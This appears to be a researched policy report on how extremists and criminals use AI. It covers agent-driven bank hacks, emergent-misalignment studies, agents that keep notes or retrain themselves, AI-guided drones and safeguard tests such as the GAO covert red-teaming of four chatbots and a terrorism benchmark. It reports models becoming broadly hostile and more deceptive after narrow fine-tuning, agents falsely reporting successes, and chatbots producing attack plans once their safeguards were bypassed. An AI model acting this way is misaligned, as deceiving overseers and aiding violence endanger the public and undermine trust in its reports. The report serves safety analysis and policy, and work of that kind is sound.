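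The security company CrowdStrike traced the campaign to a possible suspect, a 26-year-old in Guangdong, China. According to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026), the person had used Claude in another session to write a résumé containing personal details, which helped investigators. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence in its broader assessment that the attacker was a Chinese speaker seeking money. A man who answered a phone number from its report said he knew nothing about it. South Korean police opened an investigation in October, and the reports from that month describe no arrest.

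The attacker used Claude Code and an open-source agent built for testing network security. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that several other companies' models were also involved, so the attacker would still have had other models if one provider had closed the attacker's accounts. *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the open-source agent's developer stopped publishing it on 8 October, citing misuse. People who had already downloaded the agent still have their copies, as happens with published model weights.

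The second case did lead to arrests. Later in October, Seoul police announced they had caught seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, including hospitals and private academies. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) says the group demanded a total of 360 million won, about $272,000, from 38 of them. Police detained the alleged ringleader, who was 32, and referred him to prosecutors. They continued to question the others.

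The group's break-ins began in September 2025, and it started using AI tools at the end of August 2026. 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, reports that the group then broke into 60 organisations in 44 days. That leaves about 30 for the previous year, so the number of break-ins per day rose roughly sixteenfold. Some of the increase could have come from practice, easier targets or a decision to work faster. Even so, it is hard to explain such a large and sudden change unless AI caused much of it.

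President Lee Jae Myung said after the bank attacks that AI had made hacking easy even for people without specialised skills. The alleged ringleader's background seems to support this only partly. Police presented the suspect as self-taught, and the suspect had no formal background in information technology but had carried out simulated attacks for a security company between 2019 and 2022. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic investigated were computing students, and one had been an intern at a security company. These cases support the view that agents greatly increase what a moderately skilled person can do, but they are weaker evidence that a complete beginner could do the same.

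Cases without a known outcome also continue to appear. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who reportedly used autonomous agents to break into more than 100 company websites. Attackers who are caught, or whose AI provider publishes a report about them, are probably less careful than most, so the known cases may understate what more careful attackers do with agents.

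### When narrow training makes a model hostile

In all these cases, people directed a model whose training was supposed to make it behave well. Researchers studying emergent misalignment test how stable that good behaviour is. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure computer code could unexpectedly make it broadly hostile on questions that had nothing to do with code. Anyone who fine-tunes a model could therefore change much more of its behaviour than they meant to.

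Later studies have confirmed the effect but found it uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was broad, but that a model answered some questions much worse than others. The internal activity a question produced in the model before the narrow training could help predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards. The training also changed the model's internal activity in partly similar ways on the training material and on unrelated questions. This suggests that the training produces hostility partly by acting on patterns already present in the model.

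Zhang and colleagues also tried several training schedules for one narrow task, to see whether a model could learn it equally well without the wider change. They found no strong example of this. Such a schedule could give companies that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes a simple way to avoid the problem. The search covered only one task, so it doesn't rule out such a schedule for others.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on 13 models and found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and its loss of alignment, which means that size accounted for about 45 percent of the variation. The two smallest models barely changed, and one model became better behaved. The correlation depended mainly on models with more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights.

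*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 13 sets of training data and found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment. Both results could be right if size matters mainly among very large models or only for some kinds of training data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites an experiment by Chua and colleagues (2025) with medical data, in which a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 42 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 9 percent for a smaller model of the same family. Such a large difference between models well below 200 billion parameters suggests that the training data affects the size at which the vulnerability begins.

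Misalignment is also hard to measure, because further training can damage a model's abilities and a confused answer may look like a hostile one. For this reason, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measured several behaviours separately and found that deception increased most consistently across models. It ran each combination of model and data only once, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance. Its general conclusion that a single score for misalignment hides too much still seems sound.

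These findings have limited relevance to extremists. They show that a model's good behaviour can be fragile under further training, though deliberately removing an open-weight model's safeguards is a different aim. A broadly hostile model would also be a poor tool for a group planning an attack, which would want accurate answers and obedience. If the model had become more deceptive, it might give false information to its owners as readily as to anyone else. And the experiments mostly measure how models respond to test questions. Praising violence in an answer does not show that a model would pursue a violent plan for days, or that it could carry one out.

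### Agents that keep notes and agents that retrain themselves

When people say an agent "improves itself", they can mean two very different things. The agent may save notes, instructions and software that help it do better next time, while its model stays the same. Or it may retrain its model, which changes the weights and could make the model more capable.

Agents that keep notes already exist. Auto-GPT saved files in 2023, and the Chinese-speaking group with the two students went much further. Anthropic says the group's agents kept records of targets, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each session could start where the last one had stopped. The group also built a store of knowledge for finding security flaws. Some of the work continued while the group's members were away, and one line of research produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

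A Russian espionage group in the same report had agents that checked whether security products detected its malware. If a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. People stepped in mainly to refine the written procedures that the agents followed. This kind of learning from failure can be dangerous even without any change to the model's weights. A provider can ban the attacker from using its model, but the attacker keeps the notes and software on its own machines, and another model may be able to use them.

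Retraining is much harder, partly because the agent needs the model's weights, which none of the attackers who used Claude had. Someone with an open-weight model has the weights but still needs enough computing power. Training usually takes considerably more computing power than running the same model, because the computer has to work out how to change the weights as well as what the model should answer.

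Small changes to a model take relatively little computing power. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tested 104 combinations of model and data by training a small addition to each model instead of all its weights. It did not repeat the runs, because that would have taken substantially more computing power and time. This kind of training can change a model's behaviour or adapt it to a task. Making a leading model more capable in general takes much more work, closer to building one from scratch.

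An agent that retrains itself also needs good data and a way to tell its successes from its failures. A computer can test a program by running it. Some parts of hacking are similar, since an attempt either gets into a test system or does not. There is no such quick, repeatable test for a plan for physical violence. An agent that learned from its own reports without checking them could learn its own mistakes. The Claude agents in the 2025 espionage campaign reported successes that had never happened, and training on those reports would have rewarded false claims.

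Seriously improving a model can take a lot of data, as some Chinese AI companies' use of distillation suggests. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that Anthropic accused seven laboratories in China of doing this to Claude without permission, starting in February 2026. Operators affiliated with Alibaba ran the largest campaign, which reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. An extremist group would have trouble running a similar campaign unnoticed, and would then still have to train a model on the results.

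Expertise is another obstacle. Somebody has to choose the data, recognise when training has gone wrong, and check that an improvement in one area has not damaged another. Even professional researchers can mistake a loss of ability for a change in behaviour, so a group without any researchers might make its model worse without realising it. A sufficiently capable agent could do some of this work, so expertise is a less durable obstacle than hardware. But the agent would have to be good at AI research before it began to improve itself, so a group with a weak model could not count on starting the process.

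None of the hostile campaigns of 2026 described here involved an agent that made itself more capable by retraining its own model. However, most of the evidence comes from companies that would not see training done on somebody else's computers.

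## Can AI be connected to weapons, and have armed groups done it?

AI can be connected to weapons, and armies already do it. Armed groups ask chatbots for advice on weapons and carry out a growing number of drone attacks, but there is no confirmed public case of one of their drones choosing its own target.

### Advice, commands and recognition

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can advise the people who build or use a weapon and turn a person's request into commands for a machine. A recognition model only finds or follows a particular kind of object, such as a vehicle, in camera images. It usually runs on a small chip inside the weapon, and it can't hold a conversation or plan an attack.

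Recognising objects in pictures is a narrow task, so a small model can do it. Software for this is years older than today's chatbots and runs on cheap chips in phones, security cameras and cars. A weapon in flight also has to react within a fraction of a second and may lose its radio link, so a huge model on a distant server would be a poor choice even for an attacker who had stolen one. Protecting the weights of frontier models therefore does little to keep recognition models out of weapons, though it may help slightly because a capable general-purpose model could help somebody write the software for a recognition model.

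Weapons also differ in how much they leave to software. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action. Most armed drones are steered by a pilot watching live video. On some drones, the pilot chooses a target and software keeps the drone pointed at it. Others fly without a pilot to a location entered before launch, but they don't select targets either. Writers often call all of these drones "autonomous" except those a pilot steers throughout, so a claim of autonomy needs checking against what the drone did.

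### General-purpose models and weapons

In January 2025 OpenAI cut off a developer who had linked its model to a motorised rifle. The developer had posted videos of the device aiming and firing in response to spoken requests. OpenAI said it had spotted the policy breach and told the developer to stop before journalists asked about it.

The case shows that one technically skilled person could get a commercial model to operate a gun. Nothing public suggests that the developer had an extremist motive or hurt anyone. A person gave the orders, and the model translated speech into movements. Remote-controlled guns existed long before language models, so the AI mainly made this one easier to control by voice. Closing the account, one kind of kill-switch, cut off the developer's access to OpenAI's model, but the developer still had the rifle and its motors.

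Armed groups have used general-purpose models for advice. Former Boko Haram members described asking chatbots about captured weapons and explosives. In a more ambitious case, Harisi (2026) reports in *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* that the rebels used it to design and build guided weapons. One project was a family of proposed missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which is normally associated with the most advanced military powers. AGSI's *AI Is Reshaping the Yemen Battlefield* (2026) also says AI is entering the conflict through weapons engineering and US-supported targeting operations.

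A proposal for a missile is far from a working missile, and an ambitious design may reflect what the users asked for more than what they could make. But the Houthis, Yemen's main rebel movement, are unusually well placed to use engineering advice, unlike a lone extremist with no workshop, engineers or test range. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief for Australia's Lowy Institute, describes their long-range drone programme, which has had technical and logistical support from Iran.

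### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most disputed claim that a weapon selected human targets autonomously concerns Libya. In March 2021, a panel of experts reporting to the UN Security Council wrote that drones and lethal autonomous weapons had attacked troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar a year earlier, as they retreated from forces allied with the UN-recognised government. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, as an example, and said the weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator. Many news outlets presented this as the first time a weapon had attacked people autonomously.

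The panel's report doesn't support such a strong claim. The panel gave no evidence that a Kargu-2 had selected a target in that battle, and didn't say whether one had killed anybody. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, and had previously advertised the drone's machine-learning abilities. An operator may also have chosen a target and the drone carried on without a data link, which would fit both accounts. Wreckage and video would look much the same in either case, so an investigator would need the drone's settings or the operator's records to tell which happened.

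The case is weak evidence about extremists, whatever the drone did, because the forces that reportedly used it were fighting for a recognised government with Turkish support and used a finished product from an arms manufacturer.

### AI guidance in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine provides much stronger evidence that states use AI to guide weapons. Paterson and Khalil say that AI has made drones there better at tracking and striking targets. In one common use, a pilot picks the target, and late in the flight software keeps the drone on course even if jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person selects the target, this drone is not an autonomous weapon.

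Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, published by the Institute for Economics and Peace, says that autonomous selection systems in conflicts such as Ukraine have cut the time between finding a target and firing to as little as five seconds, compared with about a day for cruise missiles in the 1990s. Much of that difference must come from the weapons, since a cruise missile needs planning for a distant target and a small drone may already be overhead. The figure also doesn't show how often a person still approves the attack.

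Outside Ukraine, a Swedish drone used a map drawn by a person but chose its own target, according to Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but have not spread widely. The technology therefore works at least some of the time for users with the resources of a state or an arms company.

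### Drones in the hands of armed groups

Armed groups have used drones for more than twenty years. Paterson and Khalil trace the practice to Hezbollah, which flew Iranian-made drones over Israel as early as 2004. Islamic State later turned consumer drones into weapons, and Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. In January 2024 a drone attack by the militia Kataib Hezbollah killed three American service members in Jordan. Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* calls theirs the first recorded American deaths from enemy drones.

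The Reuters investigation *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest detailed figures, which cover West Africa and come from ACLED, an organisation that records conflicts. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, carried out 187 drone attacks between 2023 and mid-November 2026. Adding attacks by the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in Mali, and its predecessors brings the total to 235. ISWAP, one of the two Boko Haram factions, has used attack drones 15 times since 2024.

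These numbers show how quickly drones have spread, but not that autonomy has spread. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe drones that remote pilots steer by live video. In their opening scene a drone "locks on" to a Russian military vehicle, but that is a reporter's description of a video, which would look the same whether a skilled pilot or tracking software was aiming the drone.

The Al Habtoor Research Centre claims that a decisive shift to fully autonomous systems is under way, with the Houthis as a leading example. Its evidence is a July 2024 attack on Tel Aviv, in which a drone flew a very long way and got past air defences. That shows good navigation, but not that the drone identified a target, since somebody could have entered the destination before launch.

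Other specialists treat armed groups' use of autonomous drones as a future possibility. Zachary Kallenborn and John Sullivan write in HSToday's *From Autonomy to Swarms* that such groups can increasingly use these drones, but their examples are hypothetical. Vision of Humanity reports that 565 armed groups carried out at least one drone attack between 2018 and 2025. That total includes national militaries and criminal networks, so it is not a count of terrorist groups with drones, and it does not show how the drones found their targets.

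The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that no armed group has used an autonomous weapon, because these groups publish videos of their attacks and would gain prestige from showing one off. But outsiders can't identify an autonomous weapon from video alone, and few investigators get to examine the wreckage in places like northern Mali. A group might also have used tracking software without outsiders noticing.

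Past behaviour suggests that armed groups will follow states after a delay. CSIS observes that terrorists usually adopt technology already on sale or proven by states and companies. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* argues that drone advances from the war in Ukraine are lowering the barriers for violent extremists. Jamming breaks the link between pilot and drone, which gives these groups a reason to want autonomy. A group that seldom faces jamming and has plenty of willing pilots has much less to gain from autonomy.

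### Munitions, skills and testing

AI models cannot supply the explosives that a drone would carry. Dass (2026) notes in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* that commercial drones can carry only limited payloads, although an attack with one can cause a great deal of panic. The payload limit restricts the harm from any single drone, however good its software is. An attacker who used more drones would need to buy or make more munitions without being noticed.

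Weapons also fail. In JNIM's first recorded drone attack, in September 2023, a drone dropped two explosive devices on a rival militia and neither went off. Three years later the group was the region's most prolific user of attack drones. It could learn from its failures because it was fighting a war and had many chances to try again. Someone planning one attack in a European city might get a single attempt, and any rehearsal could attract the police.

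Skilled people have mattered a great deal to armed groups' use of drones in West Africa. A spokesman for the FLA told Reuters that Ukrainians trained its members in 2023 on a 30-day course outside Mali. The group first used attack drones about ten months later. Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that it supports illegal armed groups in the region. UN experts say Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach drone skills to its West African affiliates. Sending instructors that far suggests that manuals and chatbots were not enough.

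ABC News' *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones for attacks* (2026) reports on a study by the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, that found ISWAP had moved from looting drones to making them in its own workshops. The institute considers this especially significant because no foreign state backs the group, although the Islamic State provided trainers.

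The institute's description of production on a "commercial scale" is also hard to reconcile with ACLED's count of only 15 attacks in nearly three years. Some of the drones may be for reconnaissance, and ACLED may miss attacks in remote areas. The institute relied on insurgent informants and intelligence sources, who could have exaggerated. It is safer to conclude that ISWAP has people who can build and modify drones, but that the size of its production is uncertain.

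Autonomy is harder to achieve because, according to Paterson and Khalil, developing AI navigation takes advanced coding ability, specialist knowledge and somewhere to test. A recognition model that works well on clear pictures may fail in dust or poor light, or mistake a group's own vehicles for the enemy's. Finding those faults takes repeated trials under realistic conditions, which few extremists outside a war zone could carry out in secret.

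According to the same brief, AI reduces the skill an operator needs, through assisted navigation and object recognition. Such a system can still be hard to develop, but the need for expertise protects the public only if extremists have to develop it themselves. Those who buy a finished system from a manufacturer, or find one an army has lost, can skip most of that work.

Autonomy would also be of limited use to some attackers. Software that distinguishes between kinds of targets matters most to attackers who care which target they hit. Someone who wants to kill as many strangers as possible can choose a crowded place without it. Kallenborn and Sullivan warn that "novel does not mean better" and want threat assessments to compare drones with attackers' other options.

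General-purpose AI advice could weaken several of these limits sooner than autonomy does. Ryan Brobst, in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, says that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed terrorist attacks, and that easier access to information can overcome them. He wants AI companies to take conventional weapons as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Advice helps less with logistics than Brobst implies, since someone still has to obtain and move the materials. It could help most with mistakes that attackers don't know they are making.

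### Controls at the weapon's end

Controls on explosives, drones and airspace don't depend on the AI model an attacker uses, so they are valuable against recognition models, which nobody can keep secret.

Limits on explosives and their ingredients affect far fewer legitimate buyers than limits on drones do. The European Union, for example, restricts the sale of certain ingredients to the public. Governments have to keep such rules in force, however. The United States had anti-terrorism standards for facilities that hold dangerous chemicals, but Congress let them lapse in 2023, and *From Autonomy to Swarms* noted that they were still expired. Such rules also do little to stop an insurgent group that can capture munitions from an army.

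Drones and their parts are harder to control because farmers, film crews and hobbyists buy the same products as armed groups. Reuters could not determine where the West African groups had obtained their drones, although experts said smugglers had brought commercial models into the desert. ISWAP's workshops add to the difficulty, since a rule about finished drones doesn't cover one that a group builds itself. Paterson and Khalil want specific policies on 3D printing for a similar reason.

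Many countries have tried to build restrictions into drones. Remote identification makes a drone broadcast its identity, while geofencing uses its location to keep it out of places such as airports. Both help against careless owners and give the police a lead after an incident. Neither reliably stops a determined attacker, who can disable the features or build a drone without them. In 2024, about 350 drone intrusions were reported at 100 American military installations, and weeks of investigation failed to identify the operators.

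Geofencing has also depended on one company's goodwill. DJI, a Chinese manufacturer with about 70 percent of the world's consumer drone market, announced in November 2025 that it would remove its hard restrictions everywhere, so its drones would warn users but let them decide whether to fly. The following month, the US Federal Communications Commission moved to ban sales of new DJI products. The ban would not affect drones in other countries or those Americans already own, and it may deprive American police and rescue services of equipment they rely on.

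Counter-drone defences detect a drone and then jam it, capture it or shoot it down. Governments have given their police and armed forces more power to use them. Britain did so in the Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021, after drone sightings disrupted Gatwick Airport in 2018. In December 2025 the United States passed the Safer Skies Act, which lets state and local police protect certain sites. Germany has been preparing similar powers.

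Counter-drone equipment is cheap compared with conventional air defence, but each system covers only a small area and needs constant attention, so a government can defend a stadium for an afternoon but not every market and school. No single type of sensor finds every drone, so protecting a site properly takes several systems. Allen (2026) similarly concludes in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* that African governments will need layered defences. A drone brought down over a city may hurt people, and the law often restricts jamming because it can disrupt other users of the airwaves.

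Autonomy would make jamming in particular less effective. *From Autonomy to Swarms* points out that American homeland defences have often relied on jamming, and that a drone that doesn't need a pilot's instructions is less affected when the link fails. Shooting at a drone still works, and so do some much older protections. Fences and bollards, for instance, would stop a self-driving car full of explosives as well as they stop one with a driver.

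Police work has a better public record than any of this technology. Paterson and Khalil list several plots that authorities stopped before an attack, including plans in 2024 to use drones against a Pride parade in Phoenix and a power station in Nashville, and a 2025 plan to use them against Belgian politicians. In November 2025, Australian police arrested seven people in Queensland and found explosive material and an explosive device mounted on a drone. These cases don't show how many plots the police missed, and some of the plotters might have failed anyway. They do suggest that investigators have more chances to notice someone building a physical weapon than someone working only on a computer.

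### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. The convention's seventh review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted binding rules, and Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations.

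The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. The convention decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was also removed during the final night. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

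Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so this account comes from one side of the dispute, but the outcome is not in doubt. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war, also regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it positively or negatively. The existing laws of war, including the ban on attacking civilians, still apply to autonomous weapons.

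Even a strong treaty would affect armed groups such as JNIM only indirectly, because they can't join a treaty among states. The laws of war apply to every side in a civil war, so international law can still bind these groups, but a group that already massacres civilians is unlikely to obey a new rule about how its weapons choose targets. *Rogues with Robots* reports that many governments resist binding limits on new weapons partly because they know such groups "will respect no such fetters".

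A treaty on autonomous weapons could still hinder armed groups, because they often get their weapons and skills from others. Iran has supported the Houthis and Hezbollah, and ISWAP looted drones before it began making them. A treaty could require states to control exports, guard their stocks and stop supplying autonomous weapons to allied armed groups. It could also require them to criminalize possession, which would let police act before an attack. If states built fewer such weapons, armed groups would have fewer to capture or copy.

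A treaty would do less to restrict civilian technology. Consumer drones and recognition software have too many ordinary uses for states to ban them, and a group with capable engineers could combine them without a military supplier. The treaty would probably have the most effect on finished weapons, which matter most to groups that can't build their own.

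## How well do safeguards and access controls on hosted models hold?

Safeguards on hosted models stop many harmful requests, but they have not reliably stopped people who keep trying. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, got feasible attack plans from all four chatbots they tested. With access controls, a provider that fails to block a request may still notice the user later and close the account. How much an attacker gains in the meantime is disputed.

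### The layers of control

The first layer is refusal training, in which the developer gives the model examples of harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. When a real request arrives, the model's decision depends almost entirely on the text of the conversation. It can't check who is typing or what that person has done on other services. A pharmacology student and a poisoner may ask the same question in the same words, so the developer has to choose between refusing both and answering both. Refusal training also makes refusals likely rather than certain, so a model that refuses a request 99 times may answer it the next time.

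Filters form the second layer. GAO distinguishes safeguards that developers build into a model from those they add around it as separate software. An input filter checks the request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. Many filters are small AI models that recognise a particular kind of dangerous content, and a provider can update them without retraining the main model.

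False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Suppose one conversation in a million comes from somebody planning an attack, and a filter wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. Even if the filter caught every attacker, it would flag about a thousand harmless conversations for each real one. This gives providers a reason to reserve their strictest filters for a few subjects with the worst consequences, such as biological weapons. Planning an ordinary attack looks much more like harmless research, so a filter for it would produce far more false alarms.

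Account monitoring covers many conversations over days or weeks, which is how Anthropic found the 2025 espionage campaign. But it often catches misuse too late, as it did then, and a banned user can open another account. Boko Haram's AI teams had accounts on several platforms, and former members called the refusals they met manageable. Monitoring also reduces honest customers' privacy somewhat, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles.

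The fourth layer is identity checks, which may require a phone number, a payment card or an official document. They make it harder for a banned user to come back and can give the police a name. They don't reveal what the customer intends, so a lone attacker with no criminal record would pass. Someone with stolen credentials, such as the French-speaking activist, avoids the check. Strict checks would also exclude some people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents.

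Finally, a developer can release a model only to users it has vetted. Some vetted-access programmes give selected organisations a very capable model before anyone else. Others give approved professionals a version that refuses less, because a security researcher examining malicious software would otherwise run into constant refusals. The developer then has fewer customers to watch and knows roughly what each should be doing, so odd behaviour is easier to spot. But it vets an organisation only once and may never meet the employees and contractors who use the account. An account with fewer refusals is also more useful to anyone who steals it.

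Extra safeguards help most when they draw on different information. Refusal training and filters both depend on the text of the conversation, so a request that gets past one may well get past the other. A payment record or a month of account history gives the provider evidence that the user can't change by rewording a request.

### The GAO tests

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, describes covert tests of the four most-used chatbot platforms in the United States: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each. All four produced feasible plans, each in under 12 hours.

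Every platform responded to some of the prompts by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past these safeguards with techniques that GAO calls common. Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the investigators first tried prompts from published sources, including academic studies, and that these failed on all four platforms. A company that tested its model only with such prompts could therefore have concluded that its safeguards worked.

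In every GAO test, an investigator needed less than 12 working hours to get potentially feasible information from the platform. GAO had decided beforehand to end each test as soon as the platform produced such information, or after 24 working hours without any. GAO warns that the time could vary with the subject and the user's experience.

GAO called information viable if a person could probably carry out a plan made with it, whether or not the plan was likely to succeed. Investigators checked what they safely could by visiting locations and consulting specialists, including a bomb squad commander. They did not build anything and could not verify every step. They found mistakes in some of the plans, including wrongly placed roads.

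Those mistakes would matter more to a real attacker than to GAO, whose investigators could ask a bomb squad commander which answers were right. A lone extremist would have to guess or find out by trying, and an error might ruin the attack or kill the attacker. But some errors are easy to correct on a visit, and an organised group may have members who know enough to spot the rest.

The tests provide very little basis for comparing the platforms. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO tested each platform once and did not disclose which produced which result. The true success rate is also uncertain, because there were only four attempts, all successful. Investigators who typically succeeded half the time would still have about a one-in-sixteen chance of succeeding in all four. But safeguards that failed half the time would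 still be poor protection, because an attacker can try again.

Some enforcement came after the user had received the plans. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the covert account once testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. A late suspension can't undo what the user has already read, but it can prevent further help, and an alert passed to the police in time might prevent the attack.

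Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, all told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system. It said it took the finding seriously but could not verify GAO's results. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI said it was working to make each new model safer.

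Google's point is fair, since chatbots change within months, but a newer model is not necessarily safer. Only repeating the tests could show whether the improvements would have stopped the same investigators. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, acknowledged the companies' assurances but told reporters that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state.

OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three, less than one percent, fell short of its current policy. GAO nevertheless found the information from every platform sufficient for a viable plan. Both assessments can be right, because OpenAI counted individual responses while GAO judged all the information a user had at the end. A few bad answers may be enough, and many harmless ones can add up to something useful. To know how well its safeguards work, a company has to assess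 whole conversations as well as single answers.

### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

Four tests can't show which subjects the safeguards cover well. A benchmark, which puts the same questions to many models, is better suited to that. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) presents the first results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published on 1 July. The organisation put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 leading models. Each prompt was a single question in English with no follow-up, and together the prompts covered 26 of the 151 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation had identified.

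About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search provides. The models refused fully in 57 percent of responses. In another 15 percent, they began with a refusal and then supplied the content. Software that only checked for a refusal at the start of an answer would have counted both groups as refusals, for a rate of 72 percent.

Models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about some other kinds of weapon. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to extend refusal training beyond the most recognisable threats. Changing the wording around the same technical request raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent, which suggests that many models react more to how a request sounds than to what the answer would let someone do.

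The pilot is only partly a test of hosted models, since 23 of its 27 models were open-weight and only four were closed. The sample also deliberately included two open-weight models with their safeguards removed, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. These two account for little of the poor overall result. Leaving them out would raise the rate of full refusal from 57 to about 61 percent, assuming every model received the same number of prompts.

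Open-weight models did not always do worse than closed ones, as the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest along with Anthropic's Claude. The ranking doesn't distinguish models that refuse from models that know too little to be useful, though either can do well on such a test. The difference matters because the next, more capable version of a model tends to have the knowledge the earlier one lacked.

Tech Against Terrorism says its figures understate the real risk. This is plausible for what the models themselves would reveal, since real users can ask follow-up questions. It is less clear for a hosted service as a whole, because a benchmark of single questions doesn't test account monitoring. A commercial chatbot's provider might close an account long before its user had finished asking hundreds of questions about massacres.

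The October results covered many more models. *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (CBS News, 2026) reports that three in five of more than 130 models failed. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports the same failure rate and adds that the hundreds of prompts imitated people organising terrorist activities. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

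The July and October figures don't show that safety got worse, because the "third" in July was a share of responses, while the "three in five" in October was a share of models, and a single unsafe answer could fail a model. If a test had 300 requests on mass-casualty subjects, a model that handled each one safely 99.7 percent of the time would still have about a 59 percent chance of failing. The strict standard makes sense for subjects where one good answer could help kill many people, but it is less useful for distinguishing a model that rarely gives an unsafe answer from one that helps almost anybody.

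One organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, chose the questions, set the standard and graded the answers. It campaigns against terrorist use of technology and offers to help developers with their testing, so it has some interest in the problem looking serious. That doesn't make its results wrong, and it paid for the first benchmark itself. But other specialists might disagree about which answers count as "usable". Publishing every prompt and answer would let outsiders regrade the answers, but it would also give attackers the most dangerous ones.

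In a separate test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN found similar weaknesses in how ten hosted chatbots respond to teenagers planning violence. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* reports that only Claude reliably discouraged the violence, and even it refused in only 68 percent of responses. Snapchat's My AI refused in 54 percent. CCDH also has a cause to promote, and its method differed from Tech Against Terrorism's, so the two groups' percentages aren't comparable. Still, GAO, Tech Against Terrorism and CCDH separately found that widely used models often give help they should refuse.

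### If the information is already online

GAO says the information in its plans was not new, which supports part of a common objection to all these tests, that blocking a chatbot achieves little because an attacker could find the same information with a search engine. But GAO was impressed that the platforms could turn this information into viable plans within hours, when it would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

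The objection is often right about single facts. But planning an attack also requires someone to find the pieces, reject the wrong ones, notice what is missing and fit the rest together, and a chatbot can do much of this. Saving time may matter too, because a long preparation gives relatives, shopkeepers and the police more chances to notice something, and gives the attacker more time to give up. However, all of GAO's tests used AI, and no second team planned the same attacks without it, so the tests did not measure how much time AI saved, and the "weeks or months" are an estimate.

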